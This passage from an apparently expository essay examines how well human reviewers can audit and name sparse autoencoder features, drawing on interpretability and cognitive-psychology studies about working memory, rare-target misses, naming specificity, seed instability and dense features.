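None of the changes to the rules had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the difficulty showed up as extra time instead, because they had told people to put accuracy before speed. The participants could also look at the rules while answering, so they had less to hold in memory. These results are fairly encouraging for reviewers who can work slowly. But fewer than half of the recruits passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis, so the results describe people who could already do the task.

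Across the six experiments, counterfactual questions lowered the odds of a correct answer by roughly 30 to 80 per cent compared with simulation, even though people had a 50 per cent chance of guessing a counterfactual answer correctly. Detection tests, in which a reviewer predicts which passages activate a feature, are a form of simulation. People's scores on them may therefore be a poor guide to how well they can answer the counterfactual question of what the model would do without the feature, which matters more in an audit.

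### The work of tracing one answer

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah asked how researchers can use a set of understandable pieces to understand the whole model. He listed several technical hurdles and described understanding the network as the final challenge after them, but he was optimistic that people could already begin working on it.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features for reproducing the output of a model's neuron layers. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are mainly the active features, and its edges are the direct effects that features have on one another and on the output. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

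No one can read a graph of that size, so the researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that contribute most to the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which Ameisen and colleagues call "too much information to interpret all at once". A person then uses an interactive display to label features and combine related ones into "supernodes". The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the kinds of group they needed.

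In one example, researchers gave a small model a prompt containing the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and traced how it completed the acronym with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged the three because only the word's initial D matters for this prompt. The final diagram has few enough boxes and arrows to take in at a glance.

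Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that their simplified diagrams involve subjective choices. When Anthropic announced the two papers, it put the human effort at a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. If "a few" means three, and failures take as long as successes, each satisfying result takes about 12 hours, and a person working full time would get about 170 a year.

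The best evidence that such a diagram is right comes from interventions. The model appears to find the capital of the state containing Dallas by going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results. In this case, people succeeded in understanding how a group of features works together.

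A tidy diagram can also look more precise than it is. On the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The wrong answer ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should produce an answer ending in 2, as 6 + 6 does, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about such numerology.

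### Notes, groups and practice

People regularly deal with complicated systems despite having a working memory of four chunks, so the limit can't be as severe as it first looks. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* describes two general ways around it. A person can segment a problem, working through it in steps and using each result in the next, or chunk it, as chemists do when they treat two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom as "water".

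A good display can do some of the segmenting for a reviewer. In *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, children got 89 per cent of a puzzle's features right when its parts appeared separately, compared with 56 per cent when they were combined. But this depends on the problem having separable parts, and the two features that back each other up have to be examined together. A reviewer who looked at them one at a time would record little effect from either, even with perfect notes. Halford's participants also had the graphs to refer to and still failed on five-way interactions, so having the information on paper isn't always enough.

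Chunking has produced larger gains. Miller describes an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught people to recode groups of binary digits as single numbers. For example, 101 000 100 111 001 110 becomes 504716, which has six digits to remember instead of 18. Smith's 20 subjects started with a span of nine binary digits. After five or ten minutes of study they all improved, but by less than Smith had expected, apparently because they were still translating one group when the next arrived. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits.

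An experienced interpretability researcher may have something like Smith's advantage over a beginner. But Smith's code never changed, whereas each new SAE has a new set of features, and nobody knows how much practice on one carries over to another. Newly formed groups also help less than familiar ones, as Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) note in their review of earlier work in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments in which recall tended to fall as lists got longer, even though the groups were familiar and the number of chunks stayed the same. Naming concepts can also slow people down. Lage and colleagues found that people took longer when they had to look up a name than when they read the same conditions in full.

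Grouping features greatly reduces the number of combinations to check. If a reviewer sorts 75 active features into eight groups, there are only 28 pairs of groups and 56 triples to consider. But grouping also hides differences between the features in a group. The three "Digital" features are interchangeable for an acronym but might not be for another prompt. In another graph, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately included in their Michael Jordan group a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy", because it played the right role on that prompt. An auditor who later relied on the group's label would have no reason to expect that feature to be active in a management report that mentions synergy.

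### Checking many features in a row

Checking a long list of features one at a time takes little working memory but a good deal of attention. In Mackworth's (1948) *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and their performance changed little after that.

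The signals in Mackworth's task lasted only a moment, whereas a feature page stays on the screen until the reviewer is finished with it, and a tired reviewer can take a break. The decline may therefore be smaller in feature review, or may show up as slower work. None of the human studies of features described so far measured whether reviewers got worse over a session.

The rarity of problems is probably a more serious difficulty, because it doesn't depend on fatigue. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

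The tests of human understanding described earlier all resemble the easy condition. Every trial of the intruder test contains an intruder, and in the detection tests about half the passages activate the feature. In an audit for dangerous features, nearly every page would be harmless. Reviewers could therefore do worse in an audit than their test scores suggest, even on features that are no harder to understand.

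A simple model shows why rare problems are easy to miss even for somebody who never gets bored. Suppose that each feature gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. For harmless features the impressions follow a bell curve, and for dangerous ones they follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. The reviewer flags everything above some cut-off. If half of the features are dangerous, a cut-off midway between the two curves gives the fewest errors, and the reviewer misses 7 per cent of the dangerous features. If only a share p is dangerous, the cut-off with the fewest errors, in standard deviations above the harmless average, is

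1.5 + ln((1 − p)/p) / 3

With p at 1 per cent, this comes to 3.03, slightly above the average for dangerous features. The table shows the results for 10,000 features, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Cut-off | Dangerous features missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| 3.03 | 51 | 12 | 63 |

The reviewer with the better overall accuracy misses half of the dangerous features. An audit team that rewards reviewers for overall accuracy would encourage such misses. It could instead ask them to flag anything slightly suspicious, but then it would have to pay someone to investigate about 650 more false alarms.

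Some evidence suggests that people can avoid part of the problem by working more carefully. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people change their answers, and most of the extra misses disappeared. They concluded that people had often seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that the misses persisted in a harder search that resembled baggage screening, even when people could correct themselves. Reading feature pages is slow and requires judgement, so it seems closer to the harder search.

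If the 30 per cent miss rate carried over, a clean sample would be weaker evidence that few features are bad. The earlier upper limit of about 340,000 bad features after 300 clean checks would rise to about 480,000, or to about 690,000 with the simple model's 51 per cent miss rate.

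## Giving a feature a name

To name a feature, a reviewer looks at perhaps twenty examples on its page, decides what category they belong to, and describes that category in a few words. The category leaves out some details of the examples, and the name leaves out more. However carefully the reviewer read the page, people who later search a dictionary for features about deception, or read a diagram with labelled boxes, usually see only the name.

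### Too broad, too narrow or at the wrong level

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on two text-embedding models and found features that form levels. In one SAE, a feature for food sits above a feature for potatoes, which sits above a feature for hash browns. Suppose a reviewer has to name the potato feature, which is active on exactly the 300 texts about potatoes in some collection. The counts in this example are invented.

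| Name | Texts that fit | Active texts among them | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10,000 | 300 | 100% | 3% |
| Hash browns | 20 | 20 | 7% | 100% |
| The word "potato" | 255 | 240 | 80% | 94% |
| Potatoes | 300 | 300 | 100% | 100% |

"Food" fits every example on the page, so those examples can't show that it is too broad. "Hash browns" is too narrow, which a few random examples would reveal. "The word 'potato'" is at the wrong level because it describes the wording instead of the subject. It still scores well on both measures, and only unusual texts reveal the error, such as a rosti recipe that never uses the word or a joke about a couch potato.

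People who name features by hand tend to give them short names. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 features of two small language models that experts had named for an earlier project. The names average 2.98 words, and there are only 235 different ones. The most common, "plural nouns", covers 101 features.

McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.5 bits. The name "plural nouns" narrows the choice to 101 features, so log₂ 101 = 6.7 bits are still needed. On average, though, a name supplies 6.65 bits and leaves 2.85, about the uncertainty of a choice among seven features.

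Some of this loss is harmless. More than half of the reused names cover features in different layers, and a reader who knows the layer can often tell those apart. The most common names are nearly all about grammar, so this collection probably contains more near-duplicates than a random sample would. But the names also leave out useful detail. The experts added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "except". Some of the features named "plural nouns" have notes restricting them to algebra or scientific text, and a reader who sees only the name will treat them all alike.

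McCann attributes the reuse of names to there being far fewer short names than features. That can't be the whole reason, because three words from a vocabulary of 1,000 make a billion combinations, enough to give each feature in a 34-million-feature dictionary 29 different names. Most of those combinations are nonsense, but people probably also stop at the first familiar category that fits.

### How long a name should be

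A longer name keeps more detail but takes longer to write and read. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a rule for such trade-offs: among explanations that are accurate enough, prefer the one that takes the fewest bits to transmit. They apply it to the SAE's activations rather than to words. If L₀ features are active on a token, the dictionary has D features and each activation takes B bits, the description length is at most about

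L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per activation, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 raw activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, an SAE could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006. They seem to have multiplied the two terms instead of adding them. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, but it is the only one of the three that loses information.

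They found a similar middle ground with images of handwritten digits. Among equally accurate SAEs, the one with the shortest description had learned pen strokes. Narrower SAEs had learned small fragments, and wider ones nearly whole digits.

The same reasoning works for names if the cost of a name includes correcting the mistakes that a reader makes with it. Take the feature for base64 that encodes plain text. Suppose that 30 per cent of base64 passages encode plain text, and count 10 bits for each word of a name. If a share p of passages needs correcting, the corrections take

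H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per passage. With the name "base64", p is 0.3. With the longer name, suppose it is 0.01.

| Name | Bits for the name | Correction per passage | Total for 10 passages | Total for 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base64 | 10 | 0.88 | 19 | 891 |
| base64 that encodes plain text | 50 | 0.08 | 51 | 131 |

The longer name is worth its extra length only after about 50 passages. A short name may therefore be good enough for a diagram of a single prompt, but not for a monitor run on millions of passages.

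### Pointing and describing

The best evidence on how well people put features into words comes from work on vision models. Colin and colleagues ran the control experiment that exposed the guessing problem in forced-choice tests, and they designed their main study to avoid that problem. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised models, trained on labelled photographs. DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP are foundation models, meant for general use and trained on images alone or on images paired with text.

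For each of 559 photographs, the researchers chose the three features that mattered most to a model's classification. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. About 440 people took part online, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it strongly and nine of the images that activate it most, with heatmaps showing where it is active in each. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

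The score for a click depends on how strongly the feature is active at that point. Let p be the share of the image where it is less active than at the click, and m the share where it is less active than its average over the image. The score is

0.5 × p / m, if the click is below average

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), if it is above average

If m is 0.7, a click on a point more active than 94 per cent of the image scores 0.9. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.40 when m is 0.7. A more demanding baseline would be the score of someone who always clicks on the most prominent object, since features that matter for classification are often on that object.

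The descriptions were scored for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average similarity between a description and the parts of the nine top examples where the feature is most active, measured by CLIP, a model that can compare text with images. Plausibility scores ran from 0.13 to 0.35, while descriptions paired with another feature's images averaged 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured by a model that compares sentences.

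| Model | Training | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

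People did better with ViT-B's features than with those of any foundation model, both at pointing and at describing. The size of the differences in plausibility is hard to interpret, because precise and loose names get similar scores. Colin and colleagues give the example of a feature that they think represents a stingray's bulging eyes. That phrase scores 0.29, and "stingray" scores 0.26, about the median for real descriptions. Measuring agreement wouldn't reveal that the name is too loose either, since several people might all write "stingray". The study is therefore much better evidence of how well people grasp a feature's general subject than of whether they describe it at the right level of specificity.

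### Confidence and accuracy

Writers' confidence was only weakly related to the quality of their descriptions, with a correlation of 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the description written with more confidence would be the more plausible of two only about 61 per cent of the time. The true relation may be somewhat stronger, because plausibility is a rough measure and noise lowers a correlation.

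People were most confident about DINOv2's features, which other researchers had held up as an example of interpretability. Yet these features came last for pointing and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Feeling sure of a name is evidently not a good reason to skip the second check. These results are also a reason to distrust ratings like Jermyn's, which give points for confidence.

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the six models that correlated with higher scores. The best predictor was locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's activation is in a small part of the image. It correlated at 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a person has little to point at when a feature is active over half a photograph. People also did better with models that group things into broad categories as people do, for example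 by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. Those correlations were about 0.85 on one dataset, but between 0.6 and 0.71 on another, where they could easily be due to chance. How well a model matched people's judgements of fine visual detail made no clear difference.

The study's conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to a model's capability is less convincing. The correlations between interpretability and performance at classifying and segmenting images were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, but six models are too few for that to mean much. A correlation of −0.60 in a sample of six is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.95 to 0.41, so more capable models may well have features that are harder to name.

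### Splitting

Names also go wrong because an SAE often has several features for what a person would call one concept. The base64 features were an example, and Ayonrinde and colleagues give a simple model of how this happens. Suppose that 10 per cent of texts are in French and 10 per cent are legal. An SAE could learn one feature for French texts and one for legal texts, or it could learn three features, for French texts that aren't legal, legal texts that aren't French, and texts that are both. A reviewer would probably name the first of the three "French", which would wrongly suggest that it activates on French contracts.

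| How often texts are both | Features learned | Average number active | Bits per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated subjects) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% (usually together) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% | 3 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Training for sparsity favours three features in both cases, because fewer are active at once. Minimising description length favours them only when the two subjects usually occur together, in which case the combination arguably should have its own name.

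Absorption can split a concept in a way no person would. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this incoherent splitting and gives the example of a feature that responds to "sta" words but not to "state".

Splitting may be less of a problem in large SAEs than researchers have assumed. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. Some broad features disappeared as the SAEs grew and came back in the largest ones. Larger SAEs also separated things that smaller ones had mixed. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE was active on mentions of "transform" and on a question about the robots in the Transformers films. The largest SAE has a separate feature for the films. "Transform" would have seemed a good name for the smaller SAE's feature, even though that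 feature mixed the two. These results come from text embeddings, so they may not apply to features that are active on single tokens.

### Matching features to human concepts

Another way to study naming is to begin with concepts that people have already labelled and look for the features that match them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this with photographs of birds, for which people had recorded 312 attributes such as the colour of the throat. For each attribute, a program picks the feature that matches it best, sets aside the birds which that feature covers, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. It stops when an extra feature no longer improves the F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity:

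F1 = 2 × correct activations / (all activations + all birds with the attribute)

Suppose 100 birds have yellow throats, and one feature is active on 60 of them and on 10 other birds. Its F1 score is 120 / 170, or 0.71. If a second feature is active on another 30 of the yellow-throated birds and on 10 more birds without yellow throats, the two together have an F1 score of 180 / 210, or 0.86.

Groups of features matched the attributes better than single features in every kind of SAE that Klotz and colleagues tried. In one SAE, half of the attributes needed up to five features each, and the rest needed more. The same feature can also help to match several attributes. Klotz and colleagues suggest that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might share a feature for yellow.

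The method can't capture a concept that requires several features to be active together, because it counts a concept as present when any feature in the group is active. If one feature represents stripes and another represents bellies, a striped belly is present only when both are active. If either feature were enough, the method would include every bird with a striped back. A feature can also match nothing on the list because nobody labelled its concept.

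To test whether a feature's match with an attribute was more than a coincidence, Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to change one attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. The matched features should then switch on or off. In one type of SAE, features from larger dictionaries matched the attributes better but responded less reliably to the edits. A feature can apparently be named after an attribute because it is active on birds with that attribute, even if it responds to something else.

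### A new training run gives different features

Even a perfect set of names applies to only one SAE, because training another on the same data produces partly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the seed, the setting that determines the random numbers training starts from. They paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This test isn't especially strict, because it allows the two directions to be 45 degrees apart. In SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of features were shared. In SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were.

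A feature with no close match in another SAE can still have a good explanation. One such explanation in the Pythia study is about abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and it scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic detection test. The closest feature in the other SAE had an explanation about characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. A reviewer could correctly approve the Supreme Court explanation and then find no similar feature after the next training run.

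Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature had on average a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. The smaller dictionary probably explains part of the difference from the earlier results, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between smaller SAEs. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared mattered much less to the model's predictions, and their explanations were mostly about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" occurs in 39 per cent of those explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

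As a group, the unstable features occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they aren't pure noise. But each SAE divides that region differently. A name for one of these features therefore describes how one SAE divided the region as much as it describes the region itself.

Stability doesn't guarantee that people can understand a feature. In the study by Colin and colleagues, DINOv2 had the largest share of features that reappeared with a new seed (84 per cent), but people were worst at pointing to its features. Researchers also don't know how often matching features deserve the same name. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether matched features in DINOv2 have the same effect when ablated, but not whether they deserve the same name, because it lacks detailed enough labels. For now, a reviewer who has approved the names in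 one SAE has to check them again after retraining.

### Seeing a proposed name first

A language model usually proposes the explanation and a person decides whether to accept it. The proposal could influence how the person reads the examples. Someone who has just read the explanation "food" might see 20 dishes and not notice that they all contain potatoes. No published experiment seems to have tested this on SAE features by comparing reviewers who see a proposed explanation with reviewers who don't.

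A proposed explanation can influence how people read a feature's examples. The closest evidence is an incident in the case study by Kim and colleagues, in which three experts used a visual tool to review an SAE with 16,384 features. For one ambiguous feature, the proposed explanations at first shaped how the examples were read, but were rejected after a second look. This incident doesn't show how often the effect happens.

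Evidence from other kinds of labelling suggests that reviewers could often be swayed by the explanation they are shown. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) had 410 people label quotes from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. Most groups felt more confident in their answers, but they weren't any faster. Grading the language model against the assisted labels raised its measured accuracy. If the same happens with features, the share of explanations that reviewers approve will overstate how many are right.

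People also find it hard to reject a wrong answer that comes with supporting evidence. In *HIVE* (2021), participants saw a vision model's identification of a bird and a heatmap of the areas of the image that had influenced it. They believed 72 per cent of the correct identifications and 67 per cent of the wrong ones. Every participant saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show that the heatmaps caused the mistaken trust, but they did little to prevent it.

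As a simple precaution, a feature reviewer could write a name from the examples before seeing the proposed one. Annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text, similarly saw the language model's label only after recording their own. This takes longer than approving the proposed name, but if the two names differ, the reviewer knows where to look for an example that would decide between them.

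## Features that are hard to put into words

Sometimes a reviewer reads a feature's whole page and can't think of any name for it. The feature itself may be hard to name, the SAE may have divided up the model's activity badly, or the reviewer may lack the right word. It helps to know whether the problem is the SAE or the vocabulary, because fixing one won't fix the other.

### Features active on much of the text

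Some SAE features, which researchers call dense, are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. Their top examples do little to explain them, because a feature active on a third of all tokens turns up in every kind of text.

Researchers didn't know for some time whether dense features came from the model or from training the SAE. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense features, but many still appeared when the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features. Dense features therefore come mainly from the model, which represents some kinds of information on a large share of tokens.

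Some dense features have simple descriptions that a reviewer wouldn't find from the usual page. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. Others affect how likely the model is to produce a token beginning with a particular letter, such as R or M. A few affect the model's confidence in its next-token prediction. This last group is active on tokens with no visible pattern and mostly promotes strings that rarely appeared in the model's training data, so a reviewer could study the pages for hours without working out what the features do.

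Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and some of the rest may be hard to explain because the SAE mixes together things the model represents separately. Suppose the model tracks a token's position in the sentence along direction a and its position in the paragraph along direction b. Both are nearly always present, so an SAE loses little by learning features for a + b and a − b instead, since it can still reconstruct both positions from them. Each feature would then respond to a mixture of the two positions, and neither would have a simple explanation.

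### Features that make sense only as a group

Other features are easy to name one at a time, but the names leave out how the features relate to each other. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open language model, represent the days of the week as points around a circle. In an idealised version, each day is about 51.4 degrees (360/7) further round than the day before, so adding two days means turning by about 102.9 degrees.

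An SAE tends to split such a circle into many features. It could use just one horizontal and one vertical feature, but a point halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), would then need two activations that add up to 1.41. A feature that points straight at it needs a single activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty favours having many features spread around the circle. A reviewer who opens the page for one of these features will probably see mostly Mondays and approve the name "Monday". The name is correct, but nothing on the page shows that Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday.

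Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping features with similar directions and plotting the activity that each group reconstructs. They then looked for groups that can't be split into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude can be split because they vary independently, and breeds of dog can be split because only one applies at a time. The weekday circle can't be split in either way. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the circles for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a measure that combines tests for both kinds of splitting.

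They also tested whether the model uses the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answers 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". The researchers replaced the model's point on the circle with the point for a different day and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping in the whole activation from a question about the other day. The circle also has positions between the days, and "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday.

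The difficulty here comes from the SAE and the habit of giving each feature its own page, since the group as a whole is well described as "position in the week." Larger groups could be harder to describe, because people can see a circle on a plot but can't see a six-dimensional shape. Engels and colleagues found few other groups they could interpret, and they don't know whether such groups are rare or people are failing to interpret them.

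### Combinations without a short name

In early layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found dense features that roughly follow parts of speech. No single part of speech predicted them well. The best predictor was a combined category of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which they called "meaningful words". For many of these features, this category predicted whether the feature was active with about 80 per cent accuracy, taken as the average of the accuracy on active tokens and the accuracy on inactive tokens.

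Linguists have a term for nearly the same union, "content words", so the difficulty was partly the reviewers' vocabulary. A reviewer with different training might not have had this difficulty. The remaining errors may follow another rule, which would make the explanation "content words, except when ...", or they may come from the SAE's mixing of directions.

Some features are themselves hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things, like the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers often set such features aside. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating explanations, filters its features with a language model instructed to reject any whose active tokens mix unrelated meanings. This filter is sensible for a project that needs clean examples, but results on the features that pass can't show how well anyone would explain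 the others.

A long explanation isn't necessarily hard to check. The explanation "citations, dialogue, HTTP requests or Korean text" rules out most text, and a reviewer can test each of its four parts separately, though this takes more work. If ten new passages are enough to test one part for missed cases, testing all four takes 40.

### Concepts that people lack

A model could also have a concept that no person has. The best-documented candidates come from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players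 don't have.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" looked for concepts in AlphaZero without using an SAE. It compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that its search rejected, and looked for a sparse direction along which the network's activations were higher throughout the chosen line. It kept a direction only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new examples, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. It then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't account for those directions better than human games did. Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates survived both steps.

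In one example of a surviving concept, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later. In another example of the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare to sacrifice a pawn beside its own king.

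Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals. They warn that this description may not capture the concept's depth, and they acknowledge that what the examples share isn't obvious. AlphaZero may have a real concept that players lack the vocabulary for because they have never needed to name it. Or the search may have found a direction that fits several positions without standing for any single idea. The description would fit many good chess plans, so it can't settle which is true.

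### How vague explanations pass

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test predictions made from an explanation, so reviewers can't use them on a feature they have no explanation for. A vague explanation is in one respect worse than none, because it can be mistaken for a successful one.

Sun and colleagues give the example of feature 7541, a dense feature in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They asked a language model to explain the feature from five passages at a time, all of which activated it. When all five came from the same document, the explanations were often precise, such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series". When they came from different documents, a typical explanation was that the feature refers to a specific concept or phenomenon by its name or a descriptive phrase.

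Suppose that this last explanation fits 95 per cent of all passages, whether or not the feature is active on them. Its measured specificity will then be about 95 per cent, and a reviewer who reads ten active passages will find that all ten fit about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). A test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages exposes the problem, because the reviewer will judge that 95 per cent of each kind fit the explanation and so will classify only half of the passages correctly.

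Dense features are difficult to test with whole passages because inactive passages can be rare. If a feature is active on 10 per cent of tokens, scattered at random, about 97 per cent of 32-token passages contain at least one active token (1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97). The few passages without any would be an unusual sample. Real activations come in clumps, which leaves more inactive passages than this, but it is still better to ask people about individual tokens than about whole passages.

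### Whether understanding requires words

Some researchers call a feature interpretable only if its meaning fits into a short statement. Paulo and Belrose trace this assumption to an earlier study of their own and to Ayonrinde and colleagues' work on description length. Short statements are practical because people can search for them, share them with somebody who has never seen the feature, and find out if they are wrong.

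Paulo and Belrose now reject the requirement. As in their intruder test, they ask only that people recognise when a feature is active. They also mention an attempt to replace a model's real activations with ones predicted from written explanations, which had mostly negative results. This suggests that current explanations leave out much of what the model needs, though the poor results could also come from the program that made the predictions.

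In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that people should coin words for the machine's concepts. A new word is shorter than a paragraph of description, and people can combine it with other words. It may also reduce confirmation bias. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". If it had a new name, such as "sentiment-M", people would be less likely to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment.

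Feature 7541 is a hard case for all three views. Sun and colleagues think it may mark one of the main subjects of whatever text the model is given. Feature 2009 points in nearly the opposite direction. In one text, 7541 was active on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 was active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference.

If the hypothesis is right, "one of the two main subjects of this text" is a short and accurate explanation of feature 7541. The feature is uninterpretable by a standard that requires a short statement about a fixed subject, but readers easily understand English expressions that refer to something different in each text, such as "the former". A reviewer can't use the explanation to predict anything about a text until they have seen which subject the feature activates on there.

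The result of an intruder test would depend on how the researchers chose the examples. If four passages came from the casino article, most people could probably pick out an unrelated fifth. If the four were about a casino, healthcare, a novel and a band, most people would probably fail. The same feature would then be interpretable by the standard of recognition in the first version of the test but not in the second.

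A new word, such as "topic-M", would make feature 7541 easier to discuss and avoid the mistaken name "casinos". But without a definition or examples, the word wouldn't help a reviewer predict anything, and Hewitt and colleagues themselves say that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. A better test for this feature would show the reviewer where it is active in the first half of a document and ask them to predict where it is active in the second half.

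### Whether existing words are enough

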